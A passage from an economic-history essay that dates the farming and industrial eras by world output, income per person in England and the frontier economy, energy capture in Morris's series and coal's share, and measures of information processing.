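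Most of the disagreement between the two models disappears when we use them to answer the same question. The dates in the next table follow from Hanson's published parameters.

| Rule | Sum of four exponentials | CES |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is twice the farming rate | 1500 | 1540 |
| Growth passes 1% a year | 1813 | 1788 |
| Growth passes 2.3% a year | 1890 | 1888 |
| Industry becomes the largest part | 1903 | 2020 |

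The two curves show almost the same growth up to 1900, but their crossover dates differ by more than a century. The crossover date depends on how fast the new mode will eventually grow, which differs between the models. A threshold on the growth rate is a much safer way to date the start of the industrial era in this series.

### Why 6.3 years when output doubles every 15?

In Hanson's data, output took about 15 years to double in the second half of the twentieth century, or nearly 18 without the adjustment for new goods. The sum of exponentials treats the 15-year doubling time as the industrial rate, but in the CES model growth has not yet settled at a final rate. Hanson (2000), replying to Finney under the same title, wrote that the growth rate in the middle of a transition is only half of what it will be at the end, so a 15-year doubling time is compatible with a final one of 6.3 years.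 He still held this view in 2004, writing in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the transition was "not over yet".

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11 per cent a year. To test how well the models could have predicted later growth, Hanson refitted them using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials then forecast a 35-fold rise in output from 1900 to 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise, while the CES model forecast a 22-fold rise. The CES model's final doubling time was nearly the same as before, at 6.4 years, but its crossover moved from 2020 to about 2060. Hanson concluded that the CES model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

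The stability of the growth rate is curious, since the fastest growth in the data to 1900 was a doubling every 26 years, nowhere near every 6.4. A curve of this shape is also hard to estimate from its early part. The excess of growth over the farming rate at first rises exponentially, and a low final rate that arrives soon looks much like a high one that arrives late. If we start from Hanson's parameters, halve the final growth rate, double the power *a* and move the crossover 67 years earlier, to 1953, the predicted growth rates before 1800 hardly change. Only the point where the curve begins to bend can separate the two possibilities, so I'd put little weight on either the 6.3-year doubling time or the 2020 crossover.

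### Does the late date only reflect industry spreading between countries?

World output adds together countries that industrialised at very different times. Britain industrialised first, followed by the rest of western Europe and North America, then Japan, and later much of Asia. Even if each country had changed abruptly, the total would have accelerated gradually, and a model fitted to it would show a long transition that no single country went through.

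Suppose the world consists of four equal regions with no growth, and each switches overnight to growth of 2 per cent a year, in 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950 respectively. World growth is then 0.5 per cent just after 1800, 1.3 per cent in 1850, 1.8 per cent in 1900 and 2 per cent from 1950. The growing regions produce more than the stagnant ones only once the second region joins in 1850. An observer who saw only the total would date the change to 1850, half a century after growth began in the first region, and would describe it as smooth.

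The spread of growth to new countries could also account for some of the 6.3 years. Countries that start late can copy what others have invented, and for a few decades they may grow much faster than the leaders ever did. The CES model doesn't represent separate countries, so this temporary boost would count as progress towards a permanently higher growth rate.

A series for the leading country alone avoids the problem, and Britain is the obvious choice. Estimates put British GDP growth at about 0.6 per cent a year from 1476 to 1781 and about 2 per cent from 1781 to the early twentieth century. A threshold of 1 per cent a year therefore puts the start of the industrial era in roughly the 1780s, some decades before the unadjusted world series crosses that threshold and more than two centuries before Hanson's CES crossover.

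But the British figures don't show a clean switch either. In the later period, growth started at around 1 per cent and kept rising, exceeding 3 per cent only well into the twentieth century. In the earlier period, Britain was already growing at 0.6 per cent a year three centuries before its factories. That rate doubles output in about 115 years, eight times faster than Hanson's farming mode. Some of this growth was recovery from the plague, as the productivity estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues suggest, though hardly all of it.

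So the objection is right about the world total and the date of 2020, but it explains only part of the slow transition. Most of the slowness would remain even if Britain were the whole world. Nothing in the British record suggests a doubling time of six years, since output growing at 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double.

### The doubling time today

World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, reaching $74 trillion, according to Open Philanthropy. That is growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. If growth stays closer to 3 per cent, the next doubling will take about 23 years.

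These two decades came after Hanson's data ended, so they offer a small test of his models. From his parameters, output between 2000 and 2019 should have grown by a factor of 2.4 under the sum of exponentials and 2.7 under the CES model. Measured output grew by a factor of 2, but that figure leaves out new goods, which Hanson's series includes. If we extend De Long's adjustment at the same rate, the factor rises to about 2.3, so the sum of exponentials was close and the CES model's prediction was too high.

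In the CES model, growth also keeps rising until well into the next century. But in the series that Hanson fitted, growth fell from 5.9 per cent a year in the 1960s to 4.1 per cent in the 1990s. AI Impacts likewise reports that the acceleration of world output faded during the twentieth century and reversed over the last fifty years of its data. Output still grows much faster than at any time before 1900. If industry is a growth mode with its own steady rate, the evidence so far favours a doubling time of 15 to 20 years over one of six years.

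## When do the eras begin if we count output per person?

Once we divide world output by population, nearly all of the farming era's growth disappears.

Rough arithmetic limits how much average income could have grown between the start of farming and the Black Death. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) puts average income in England just before the Black Death at about $800 a year in 1990 prices. Maddison took $400 as the lowest average any society could have, since bare subsistence costs about a dollar a day and every society has a few rich people. So even if income was at that floor when farming began, it had doubled only once in more than eleven thousand years. Population doubled six or seven times over roughly the same period. Italy and Spain were much richer than England, so we might allow a second doubling, but growth would still average only about 0.01 per cent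 a year. Farming may have raised income a little, but it can't have started a growth mode in income.

### Did farming make people any richer?

A modest one-off gain is still possible, and Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries gives some idea of its size. Their estimates for 1500 imply that a country that had farmed for twice as long as an otherwise similar one was about 2.5 times as densely populated but only 12 per cent richer. The margin of error on income runs from slightly poorer to about a third richer. They also found that countries whose technology advanced most between 1000 BC and the year 1 became more crowded over the next thousand years, but hardly richer.

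The income result rests on only 26 to 31 countries, compared with 128 to 147 with population estimates. That was too few for Ashraf and Galor to separate cause from effect by the method they used for density. The income estimates also come from Maddison, and if he had filled gaps by assuming that everyone was poor, the test would find no effect of technology on income even if there was one. Ashraf and Galor therefore repeated the test, first giving more weight to countries with more frequent income data and then to countries with more people. The estimated effects on income mostly rose but remained far smaller than the effects on density.

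Skeletons provide evidence that doesn't depend on income estimates. In many regions, early farmers were shorter than the foragers who came before them, and their teeth and bones show more signs of poor nutrition and infection. Likely causes are a diet of a few cereals and life in crowded villages close to animals and waste. The marks on bones are hard to interpret because they take time to form. Someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves an unmarked skeleton, so scarred bones may belong to a person who was strong enough to survive. Height avoids this problem, but farmers often had different ancestors from the local foragers and may have been shorter for genetic reasons. Health is also not the same as income. Still, the skeletons show no lasting improvement in living standards, and suggest a decline in some places.

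### England's accounts since 1270

To date the modern rise in income, we need records from before it began, and England has the best. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues estimated national output by adding up the output of farms, industries and services. For farms, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, using the accounts of medieval manors, inventories of dead farmers' property and, from 1720, farmers' account books. No such sources cover 1492 to 1553, so they inferred farm output in those years from prices and wages. They also assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population, so their estimates of these services per person cannot change.

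Broadberry reports the resulting growth rates, for England until 1700 and for Great Britain after that.

| Period | Population, per year | Output per person, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1300s | 0.27% | −0.29% |
| 1300s–1350s | −0.52% | −0.12% |
| 1350s–1400s | −1.06% | 0.76% |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.21% | 0.15% |
| 1450s–1500s | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| 1500s–1550s | 0.65% | −0.14% |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.62% | 0.19% |
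| 1600s–1650s | 0.51% | −0.10% |
| 1650s–1700 | −0.04% | 0.82% |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77% | 0.44% |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34% | 0.74% |

A simple growth threshold gives absurd results here. Income grew slightly faster after the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century than in the first half of the nineteenth. If the modern era began with the first half-century of growth above 0.7 per cent a year, it would start in the 1350s, when plague had just killed about a third of the population and left the survivors with more land each.

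The economist Simon Kuznets defined modern growth as income and population rising together, which excludes both of the early spurts. England met this condition in the late fifteenth and late sixteenth centuries, but each time it lost at least half of the gain over the next fifty years. From 1700 onwards it met the condition in every period. If we also require growth to last, the modern era begins in about 1700, when income was growing by only 0.2 per cent a year.

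### Why income, wages and productivity give different centuries

People use three measures more or less interchangeably to date the start of the rise in living standards. The real wage is what a day's work can buy. Output per person also depends on how many days people work, and includes rents and profits as well as wages. Productivity is how much a society can produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital.

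After the Black Death, wages, incomes and output per person in England rose by very different amounts. Between 1270 and 1440, the daily wage of English building workers rose by 161 per cent after inflation. People also worked fewer days after the plague, though historians still dispute how much the working year changed. Bouscasse and colleagues allow for this and estimate that real income rose by 70 per cent. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that output per person settled about 40 per cent higher. We would expect output per person to rise less than wages, because landlords earn less when workers are scarce. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity did not rise at all.

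Their method relies on a simple relationship between the three quantities:

growth of wages = growth of productivity − α × growth of population,

where α measures how strongly extra workers on the same land push wages down. They estimated α from the plague itself, comparing wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s, and got 0.7. With α known, wages and population together reveal productivity.

The formula also explains why productivity started to grow around 1600 but income only around 1650. In the simplest version of the model, productivity grew by about 0.4 per cent a year after 1600. Population was growing by 0.5 per cent a year, which pushed wages down by nearly as much as productivity pushed them up. Around 1650 the population stopped growing, and income rose quickly.

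Wages give the latest date. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's series, real wages recovered somewhat in the seventeenth century, stagnated in the eighteenth and rose sharply only after 1800. Other series show the stagnation lasting a few decades longer. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to population growth, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed employers for keeping the gains. On either explanation, wages are a poor guide to when England became more productive.

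### How firm are the English dates?

The best estimate for the first break is 1600, but it could have come much later. The simplest version of the model gives a 59 per cent chance that it came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680. The more elaborate versions give more weight to 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues originally estimated productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade from 1600 and 6 per cent from 1770. Their 2025 article has lower rates and a later second break, but the first is still in 1600.

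The size of the second break depends heavily on the model. In the simplest version, productivity growth jumps from 4 to 19 per cent a decade in 1810, but it rises only from 2 to 5 per cent once the model includes capital and allows land to become less important in production. Broadberry's calculations, which start from output rather than wages, show no acceleration. He finds productivity growth of 0.49 per cent a year from the 1640s to the 1690s, 0.31 per cent from then until the 1830s, and 0.36 per cent up to the 1860s. Both methods date the start of lasting productivity growth to the seventeenth century, but they differ on whether it sped up during the industrial revolution.

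Crafts and Mills fitted a series of straight trend lines to the logarithm of output per person. Apart from a jump at the Black Death, they found growth of 0.03 per cent a year until 1663, 0.84 per cent until 1707, 0.27 per cent until 1822 and 1.03 per cent after that. The margins of error are at most 0.16 percentage points either way, but Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from Broadberry and colleagues' account, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. An earlier study that allowed exactly two breaks, over a period extending to 2011, put them in 1582 and 1853.

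The narrow margins also depend on the assumption that growth is steady between breaks. Crafts and Mills first tried a smooth trend whose slope could change at any time, but the uncertainty was so large that they couldn't rule out zero growth at the usual 95 per cent level in any year, even in the nineteenth century. They reasonably rejected the idea that Victorian growth might have been an illusion, but a date as exact as 1663 still depends heavily on the choice of model.

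Clark disputes the data themselves. The estimates of Broadberry and colleagues imply that farm output grew fourfold between 1270 and 1870, so it must have been very low at the start. In *Growth or stagnation?*, Clark tests this in four ways. He asks, for example, whether such small harvests would have given everyone enough work in 1300, and whether farm workers could have earned more than the value of what they produced. He concludes that farm output must have grown much less. If he is right, medieval people were richer than Broadberry and colleagues think, and income rose less before the factories. According to Crafts and Mills, Clark's own estimates put income during the industrial revolution no higher than four centuries earlier.

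Yet even Clark finds slow growth in income per person from about 1600. His finding is only partly independent support for that of Bouscasse and colleagues, because they use his wage series and part of his population data. The study by Broadberry and colleagues is largely separate and also points to the seventeenth century, so that is a reasonable date for the end of stagnation in England. Growth at close to a modern pace began later, in about the 1820s. On the trends that Crafts and Mills fitted, income nearly doubled between those two dates, but more than half of the rise came in the first 44 years, so the period hardly counts as a steady growth mode of its own.

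### The leader and the world average

For other countries, the standard source is the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work. *Long term economic growth rates*, a June 2026 post on freerangestats.info, still lists the 2023 release as the latest. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries up to 2022 and includes new estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the industrial revolution. The Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) concludes that pockets of growth existed before 1820 but the world economy began to accelerate only afterwards.

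The next table compares the leading countries with the world average. The British rates up to 1913 come from Crafts and Mills, and the British rate after 1950 is an average of Broadberry's figures. The world rates are the growth rates of De Long's series, without his adjustment for new goods, minus population growth.

| Place | Period | Growth of output per person, per year | Doubling time in years |
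|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1270–1663 | 0.03% | 2,300 |
| England, then Britain | 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 83 |
| Britain | 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 260 |
| Britain | 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 67 |
| United Kingdom | 1950–2007 | 2.1% | 33 |
| United States | since about 1870 | about 2% | 35 |
| World | 1850–1875 | 0.7% | 94 |
| World | 1875–1950 | 1.1% | 63 |
| World | 1950–1970 | 2.9% | 24 |
| World | 1970–2000 | 1.7% | 42 |

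World growth in output per person reached 1 per cent a year about half a century after Britain's did. Countries catching up with the leader after the war account for most of the apparent boundary in 1950, when world growth more than doubled. Britain was catching up too. The United States had overtaken it by about 1900, and Broadberry notes that once Britain had fallen behind, it could also borrow technology from abroad. A break test on British data alone could easily date a new mode to 1950, although growth in the United States hardly changed.

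The frontier, the country with the highest productivity at the time, therefore gives the better series for dating the eras. It has no more productive country to copy, so its growth reflects what people have newly learned to do. But which country leads depends partly on how we compare prices between countries. *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares three ways to do this and discusses the biases of each.

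### A century and a half at 2 per cent

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century. There were large interruptions, especially the Great Depression and the Second World War, but income later returned close to its old trend. Over the same period Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet, and none of these brought a lasting shift to much faster growth. So by the definition of a growth mode, no new mode has begun at the frontier since the industrial one.

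Electricity and computers may have made a large difference even if growth stayed steady. Growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies income sevenfold in a century, and sustaining it takes new sources of growth, because every source eventually runs down. Factories can replace steam engines with electric motors only once, for example. If each big invention began to raise output as the gains from the previous one shrank, growth would stay steady, and without computers it might have slowed. We can't tell from the growth rate alone how much any single invention contributed.

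The steady rate also counts against Hanson's CES model, in which growth in world output is still climbing towards a doubling every 6.3 years. If that were true, income in the leading country should probably have accelerated during the twentieth century, since population growth was slowing in rich countries and could not have supplied the increase. American income did not accelerate, at least as measured by real GDP.

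Productivity is less steady than income, even in recent times. In Britain it grew by 0.1 per cent a year from 1873 to 1913 and by 1.4 per cent from 1950 to 1973, then fell by almost 0.8 per cent a year between 2007 and 2016. Someone who dated eras by British productivity might conclude that a fast era began after the Second World War and has already ended.

### Were earlier surges starts that failed?

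Income had risen for long periods in other places before it did in England. The historian Jack Goldstone calls such episodes "efflorescences", and commonly cited examples include classical Greece, ancient Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch Republic. If any of these could have become modern growth but stopped by chance, then 1600 or 1820 is only the start of the episode that lasted, and the single boundary in the income series is partly due to luck.

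Income data can't settle this for the oldest cases. Ashraf and Galor's estimates are for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, so a two-century surge could begin and end between two of them. The European records are better. Broadberry finds that growth in Italy and Spain gave way to decline, whereas Britain and the Netherlands tended to keep their gains, so their next period of growth started from a higher level. The Dutch Republic is therefore an odd example of failure, because although its growth slowed, the Netherlands was still about as rich as Britain in the mid-nineteenth century, and both were well ahead of Italy and Spain.

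Broadberry therefore describes the industrial revolution as less about growing faster and more about shrinking less often. This supports the objection, because the early years of a lasting rise may look just like those of a temporary surge. An observer in London in 1700 would have seen half a century of growth at 0.8 per cent a year and had no way of knowing whether it would last. Growth then dropped to a quarter of that rate for fifty years.

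But surges also had a ceiling, at least in the model of Bouscasse and colleagues. Wages stop rising once population growth pushes them down as fast as productivity growth pushes them up, and the level they reach depends on how fast productivity grows. Before industry, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade would eventually have doubled wages, and 6 per cent would have quadrupled them. Population responds so weakly that wages take centuries to reach that level. If productivity then stopped growing, wages would take between 115 and 356 years to lose half of the gain. Modest productivity growth could therefore lead to several hundred years of high wages within the Malthusian regime.

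Income in Britain has gone far beyond any such ceiling. It rose from about $800 before the Black Death to around $3,000 in the mid-nineteenth century, and on Broadberry's growth rates it grew almost sevenfold between 1870 and 2018. The earlier surges were real, and some may have been as fast as England's in the seventeenth century, but they seem to have lacked a way past the limits of land. In the model, productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade raises wages fourfold in the long run if land is as important as it was before industry. The same growth raises them 18-fold if land is only as important as it was in 1860, even if richer people keep having more children. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute most of the fall in land's importance to the steam engine, which ran on coal and so supplied energy without needing fields or forests.

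## When do the eras begin if we count energy?

If coal and steam freed production from the limits of land, the energy supply might date the industrial era better than incomes do. Energy also has a practical advantage over income because it is measured in physical units, and a kilocalorie was the same in 5000 BC as it is today. To compare incomes over that span, we have to price goods that people in one of the two periods had never seen.

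The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris compiled the best-known series, measuring energy as part of an index of "social development" for his book *Why the West Rules—For Now*. The book's technical companion, *Social Development* (Morris 2010), counts food, fuel and raw materials as energy capture. Food includes animal feed. Producing one calorie of meat takes about ten calories of feed, so a modern diet with plenty of meat represents about 10,000 kilocalories a day, even though anyone who ate much more than 3,000 would become ill.

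Morris thinks counting energy reveals progress that a Malthusian account misses. Extra food leads to more children, who eat it. But people couldn't easily turn firewood, pots or houses into food, so gains in these things could accumulate for thousands of years while diets stayed the same. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), he uses this argument to reject Gregory Clark's claim that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. The argument only works if family size depends on food rather than income as a whole. In Ashraf and Galor's model, families grow when any kind of income rises, so the gain disappears.

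### From six estimates to a series

Morris started from a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in *Scientific American* in 1971. Cook estimated daily energy use per person at six stages of history. His estimates include about 26,000 kilocalories for farmers in north-west Europe around 1400, 77,000 for western Europeans around 1860 and 230,000 for North Americans around 1970. Cook gave no sources, which Morris found infuriating.

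Morris used Cook's figures for orders of magnitude, then adjusted them with evidence on crops, wages, houses, pollution and trade. He worked backwards from the present to 1700, jumped to the Roman period and then to the foragers of the late Ice Age, and filled in the gaps last. His figures describe only the most developed region at each date, a "Western core" that begins in south-west Asia, moves to the Mediterranean and north-west Europe, and ends in the United States. So his series, like the series for income in the leading country, follows the frontier rather than the world average.

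The table divides his Western figures at the dates when he thinks growth sped up. The growth rates and doubling times follow from his estimates.

| Period | Kilocalories per person per day | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000–6000 BC | 4,000 to 7,000 | 0.007% | 9,900 |
| 6000–3000 BC | 7,000 to 12,000 | 0.018% | 3,900 |
| 3000 BC–year 1 | 12,000 to 31,000 | 0.032% | 2,200 |
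| Year 1–1600 | 31,000 to 29,000 | slight fall | none |
| 1600–1800 | 29,000 to 38,000 | 0.14% | 510 |
| 1800–1900 | 38,000 to 92,000 | 0.88% | 78 |
| 1900–2000 | 92,000 to 230,000 | 0.92% | 76 |

Morris associates the first acceleration with the plough, the next with early governments, and the last two with intercontinental trade and fossil fuels. He estimates that early farmers around 5000 BC captured about 8,000 kilocalories per person per day, twice as much as Ice Age foragers.

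In the "Eastern core", which is mostly China and later Japan, energy capture reached about 30,000 kilocalories under the Song dynasty around 1100 and 36,000 in 1800. During the nineteenth century, it grew fast enough to double in about 225 years. During the twentieth, the doubling time fell to 92 years, and energy capture rose to 104,000 kilocalories. The fast era therefore began about a century later there.

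A break rule applied to the Western series dates the modern era to about 1600, because growth was faster in the seventeenth century than in any earlier interval. But the margin is tiny (0.10 per cent a year, against 0.08 per cent in the fourth century BC). A threshold of 0.5 per cent a year gives 1800. With a threshold of 1 per cent there is no industrial era, because energy per person didn't grow that fast on average even in the twentieth century.

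### Was Rome really that rich in energy?

The long plateau after the year 1 depends on Morris's figure for Rome. Economic historians have estimated Roman output per person, and their figures convert to between about 4,400 and 12,700 kilocalories a day. They started with the food people need and added at most 75 per cent for everything else. Morris argues that this leaves out most of the fuel and building materials. He points to the large size of Roman houses, the lead that metalworking left in distant ice, and a single rubbish dump in Rome that holds the remains of 25 million pots. He suspects the right addition is more like 400 per cent, which gives about 31,000 kilocalories a day.

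The energy historian Vaclav Smil gave a far lower figure. He wrote that Americans today use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans did, which implies 4,600 to 7,700 kilocalories for Rome. Morris replies that this leaves Romans with about an eighth of the non-food energy that Smil gives for north-west Europe in the eighteenth century. That does seem too little, although people in Italy needed less fuel to keep warm.

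Malanima (2013) finds in *Energy Consumption in the Roman World* that energy use per person was at the same level in all agrarian societies from the fifth millennium BC to the nineteenth century. If he is right, the fourfold rise between early farmers and Rome never happened, and energy per person has no growth mode in the farming era. On Smil's highest figure, energy per person would have doubled about every 800 years between Rome and 1700, so the farming era's growth would come mainly after Rome. The three positions give quite different histories before coal. Morris's accelerations at 6000 and 3000 BC also fall in the gap that Morris filled in last.

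Morris thinks the systematic error in his estimates is probably less than 20 per cent either way. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, finds it hard to judge whether such margins are appropriate, and the disagreement over Rome is far larger than 20 per cent. Currie still expects the overall pattern to hold, because historians can measure the sizes of the largest cities better, and these show the East and West taking the lead at much the same times as Morris's estimates do. This evidence supports the comparison between regions but does little to date changes in the pace of growth.

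The estimates also depend more on other series than you might expect from their physical units. For the Byzantine Empire around 1000, Morris reduced Rome's energy figure to match an estimate that Byzantine incomes were about 20 per cent lower than Rome's. For Song China, iron production and traces of pollution suggested that energy use was at about the Roman level. He then reasoned that it must have been well below western Europe's level in 1800 because China had no industrial revolution. That may well be true, but we can't then use the figure as separate evidence that the industrial revolution began in Europe around 1800.

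### More energy does not always mean more achieved

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz accepts that energy matters but doubts that it measures a society's ability to get things done. In *How Big Should Historians Think?*, Pomeranz (2011) points out that Canadians use twice as much energy per person as the Japanese, and North Koreans use nearly twice as much as Filipinos. Climate, diet, the efficiency of machines and the mix of goods all affect energy use. Heavy industry for the military takes a great deal of energy, and beef stew takes more than stir-fried chicken.

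He considers the 43-fold gap between the United States and Bangladesh too large for such factors to explain. But they could outweigh differences of less than two to one. In Morris's figures, the Western core captured less than twice as much energy in 1800 as in 1500 BC, so the differences across more than three thousand years fall within that range.

Pomeranz also objects that energy accounts for 75 to 90 per cent of Morris's index at most dates before industrialization, while the scores for armies and information technology add very little. This is a problem for the index, but not for the energy series taken alone.

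### Energy per person and total energy

Between 10,000 BC and the year 1, energy per person in the Western core grew by about 0.018 per cent a year and world population by about 0.04 per cent. Together, these rates would double total energy roughly every 1,200 years, with at least two-thirds of the growth coming from population. The world total probably grew more slowly, because most people lived outside the core. Dating the start of farming by total energy therefore depends mostly on population and has the same uncertainty of several millennia.

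After Rome, total energy and energy per person diverge. Energy per person in the Western core fell by 13 per cent between the year 1 and 1500, while world population grew by between two-thirds and 150 per cent, depending on the estimate. Measured by total energy, the farming era continued much as before, but on Morris's figures the era's growth in energy per person had ended by about the year 100.

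### When did coal take over?

Coal gives firmer dates, at least in England. In *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016), the historian E. A. Wrigley estimates that England produced 270 times as much coal in the mid-nineteenth century as in the 1560s, and 20 times as much as in 1700. These estimates imply that production grew about 13.5-fold between the 1560s and 1700, or about 1.9 per cent a year, and then about 2.0 per cent a year until the mid-nineteenth century. Over these long intervals, coal production shows no break at the industrial revolution.

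Population grew 5.5-fold over the same three centuries, so coal per person grew only 49-fold and doubled about every 52 years. This is close to Wrigley's remark that coal consumption roughly doubled in each half-century between the reigns of Elizabeth and Victoria.

The total accelerated because coal's share grew. According to *Energy Transitions in History*, coal provided 10 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 35 per cent in 1660, 64 per cent in 1760 and 93 per cent in 1860. Coal use grew by about 2 per cent a year, which added 0.2 percentage points to the growth of the total in 1560 and 1.3 points in 1760. Hanson's sum of exponentials assumes this pattern, and here historians can observe both parts of the total rather than infer them from a fitted curve. Coal passed half of the supply in about 1710, if we interpolate between the shares for 1660 and 1760.

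Coal overtook firewood alone a century earlier. *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* uses Wrigley's data to place this in the early seventeenth century. The dates differ because firewood was only one part of the old energy supply. In Tudor times, people and draught animals provided roughly half of the country's energy, according to a VoxEU article on the energy revolution.

The dates for the world as a whole are much later. Our World in Data's *How have the world’s energy sources changed over the last two centuries?* (2021) shows wood, crop waste and charcoal as the dominant energy source until the mid-nineteenth century, and Smil estimates that coal overtook firewood in the late nineteenth century. If the total also includes food and fodder, coal can't have reached half of it until even later.

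Morris's breakdown of the Western core is hard to reconcile with the English figures. He attributes only 18 per cent of its energy to fossil fuels in 1800 and 45 per cent in 1900, which would put the crossover after 1900. Some difference is to be expected, because his core includes France as well as Britain in 1800 and he counts raw materials. But he also estimates that non-food biomass rose from 25,000 to 43,000 kilocalories per person during the nineteenth century, even though he writes that industry was replacing biomass at the time, so the English fuel data deserve more trust here.

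Even a well-established date for the rise of coal doesn't necessarily date the start of industry. Around 1050, coal was 30 to 50 per cent cheaper than wood for households in the Song capital, Kaifeng, and ironmakers there had learned to smelt with coke, but no lasting acceleration followed. In England too, people first wanted coal for heat. Morris attributes the escape from the agrarian ceiling to eighteenth-century British entrepreneurs, who later learned to turn heat from coal into motion. By the time they did so on any scale, coal was already England's main source of energy.

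### A boundary in 1950?

Syvitski, Waters and colleagues (2020), in *Extraordinary human energy consumption and resultant geological impacts*, put the boundary in the mid-twentieth century. They estimate that people have used about 22 zettajoules (22 billion trillion joules) of energy since 1950, compared with about 14.6 in the previous 11,700 years. They used this estimate to support recognizing the Anthropocene as a new geological epoch, a proposal the International Union of Geological Sciences rejected in 2024.

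The comparison doesn't establish a break in 1950. When energy use grows exponentially, people use as much in each doubling time as in all of history before it. If use had grown steadily, doubling about every 53 years, the ratio of use in the seventy years after 1950 to all earlier use would still be 22 to 14.6.

World output and population grew unusually fast after 1950, so energy use probably accelerated as well. Syvitski and colleagues find that energy use, population and productivity are highly correlated. The energy figures therefore add little independent evidence for a boundary in 1950.

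Their case for an epoch also relied on physical traces. CU Boulder (2020), in its account of the study, lists 16 large impacts on the planet around or since 1950, including fallout from more than 500 above-ground nuclear explosions. Geologists need a marker that will remain visible in rock and sediment worldwide, and fallout is an excellent one, whether or not growth changed in the same decade.

### Periods defined by the level of energy flow

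Energy can also define periods without reference to growth rates. *A rigorous periodization of 'big' history* (Aunger 2007) does this for everything since the Big Bang. Each period is a steady state that a system maintains through a constant flow of energy, as a candle flame does. A new period begins when the system moves to a persistently higher flow. Aunger expects each transition to start with a new source of energy, followed by new forms of organisation and then by ways to protect the new arrangement from fluctuations in the energy supply.

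This rule could resolve the difficulty with farming. If farming raised the level of energy capture but not its growth rate, Aunger would count it as a period, but it would not be a growth mode. The English evidence also fits his sequence, since coal had become the main source of energy before factories spread.

However, his rule makes the industrial era hard to date while energy use is still climbing, because a transition ends only when the energy flow settles at its new level. For most of the past two centuries it had not settled, though in the leading country it may have done so around 1970.

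### Growth without more energy

Cook's figure for North America around 1970 is 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, and Morris's figure for the United States in 2000 is the same. The two estimates come from different sources, so the match may be partly luck, but they suggest that energy per person grew little if at all in those thirty years. American income per person kept growing by about 2 per cent a year, or about 80 per cent in total. Other rich countries have also increased their output faster than their energy use since the 1970s.

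We can split income growth into growth of energy per person and growth of output per unit of energy. Between 1900 and 1970, energy per person at the frontier grew by about 1.3 per cent a year, if we combine Morris's figure for 1900 with Cook's for 1970. That leaves roughly 0.7 points of the 2 per cent annual growth in income for output per unit of energy. After 1970, income grew at about the same rate, but output per unit of energy accounted for nearly all of the growth.

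Only part of this was efficiency in an engineer's sense. Better engines and insulation raise output per unit of energy, but so does a shift in spending from steel to software or medical care. Importing goods that took a lot of energy to make can also raise a country's ratio, because the energy is counted in the exporting country's figures. These imports make rich countries look better than the world as a whole.

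Measured by energy per person in the leading country, the United States, a growth mode probably ended around 1970, and no faster one replaced it. Total world energy use is still growing, because poorer countries have a long way to catch up. American output also kept growing, because Americans got more of it from each unit of energy. Someone who dated eras only by energy per person would wrongly conclude that American growth stopped half a century ago.

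## When do the eras begin if we count information processing?

Some of the growth that needed no extra energy after 1970 came from software and other goods that consist largely of information. That makes information processing a natural quantity to try next, but it has no agreed long-run series. Researchers have instead measured four different things:

- brains, by their size or their number
- institutions and writing, by the records, money and publications a society uses
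- stored and transmitted data, in bytes
- machine computation, in operations per second

Nobody has found an accepted way to convert between these units, so we have to date each one separately.

### Brains

The longest series begins about 550 million years ago, when animals first became common in the fossil record. Hanson estimates that the size of the largest animal brain has doubled roughly every 34 million years since then. He combined two trends. The mass of the heaviest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Body size enters the second trend as mass to the power 2/3, so the rates combine as

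1/T(brain) = 1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) ≈ 1/34.

This comes to about 16 doublings, or roughly 65,000-fold growth. Hanson treats it as a mode that came before foraging, and foraging's doubling time was about 150 times shorter. He notes that brain size isn't directly comparable with output. The boundary between the two modes is also partly artificial, because it falls at exactly the date when he switches from brain size to world output. And the animal with the largest brain, today the sperm whale, isn't necessarily the one that does the most with it.

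If we count human brain capacity instead, the eras begin on the same dates as in the population series. Brains have hardly changed in size since before farming, so their total capacity is the number of people multiplied by a constant. Anything that information processing adds to the population series must come from the ways people store and share what their brains work out.

### Writing, money and the size of states

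In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for the point at which growing states began to need better records. They used Seshat, a databank of several hundred historical societies from the Neolithic to the middle of the last millennium, with entries typically a century apart. Seshat scores each society on nine characteristics. Four describe scale: population, territory, the size of the capital and the number of administrative levels. The other five are writing, texts, money, government and infrastructure.

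All nine tend to rise together, and a single combined score captures 77 per cent of the variation. Shin and colleagues examined another score, which captures 6 per cent. It is high when a society has more writing, money and texts than its size would suggest, and low when a society is large but keeps poor records. On average, this score falls, then rises, then falls again as societies become more complex.

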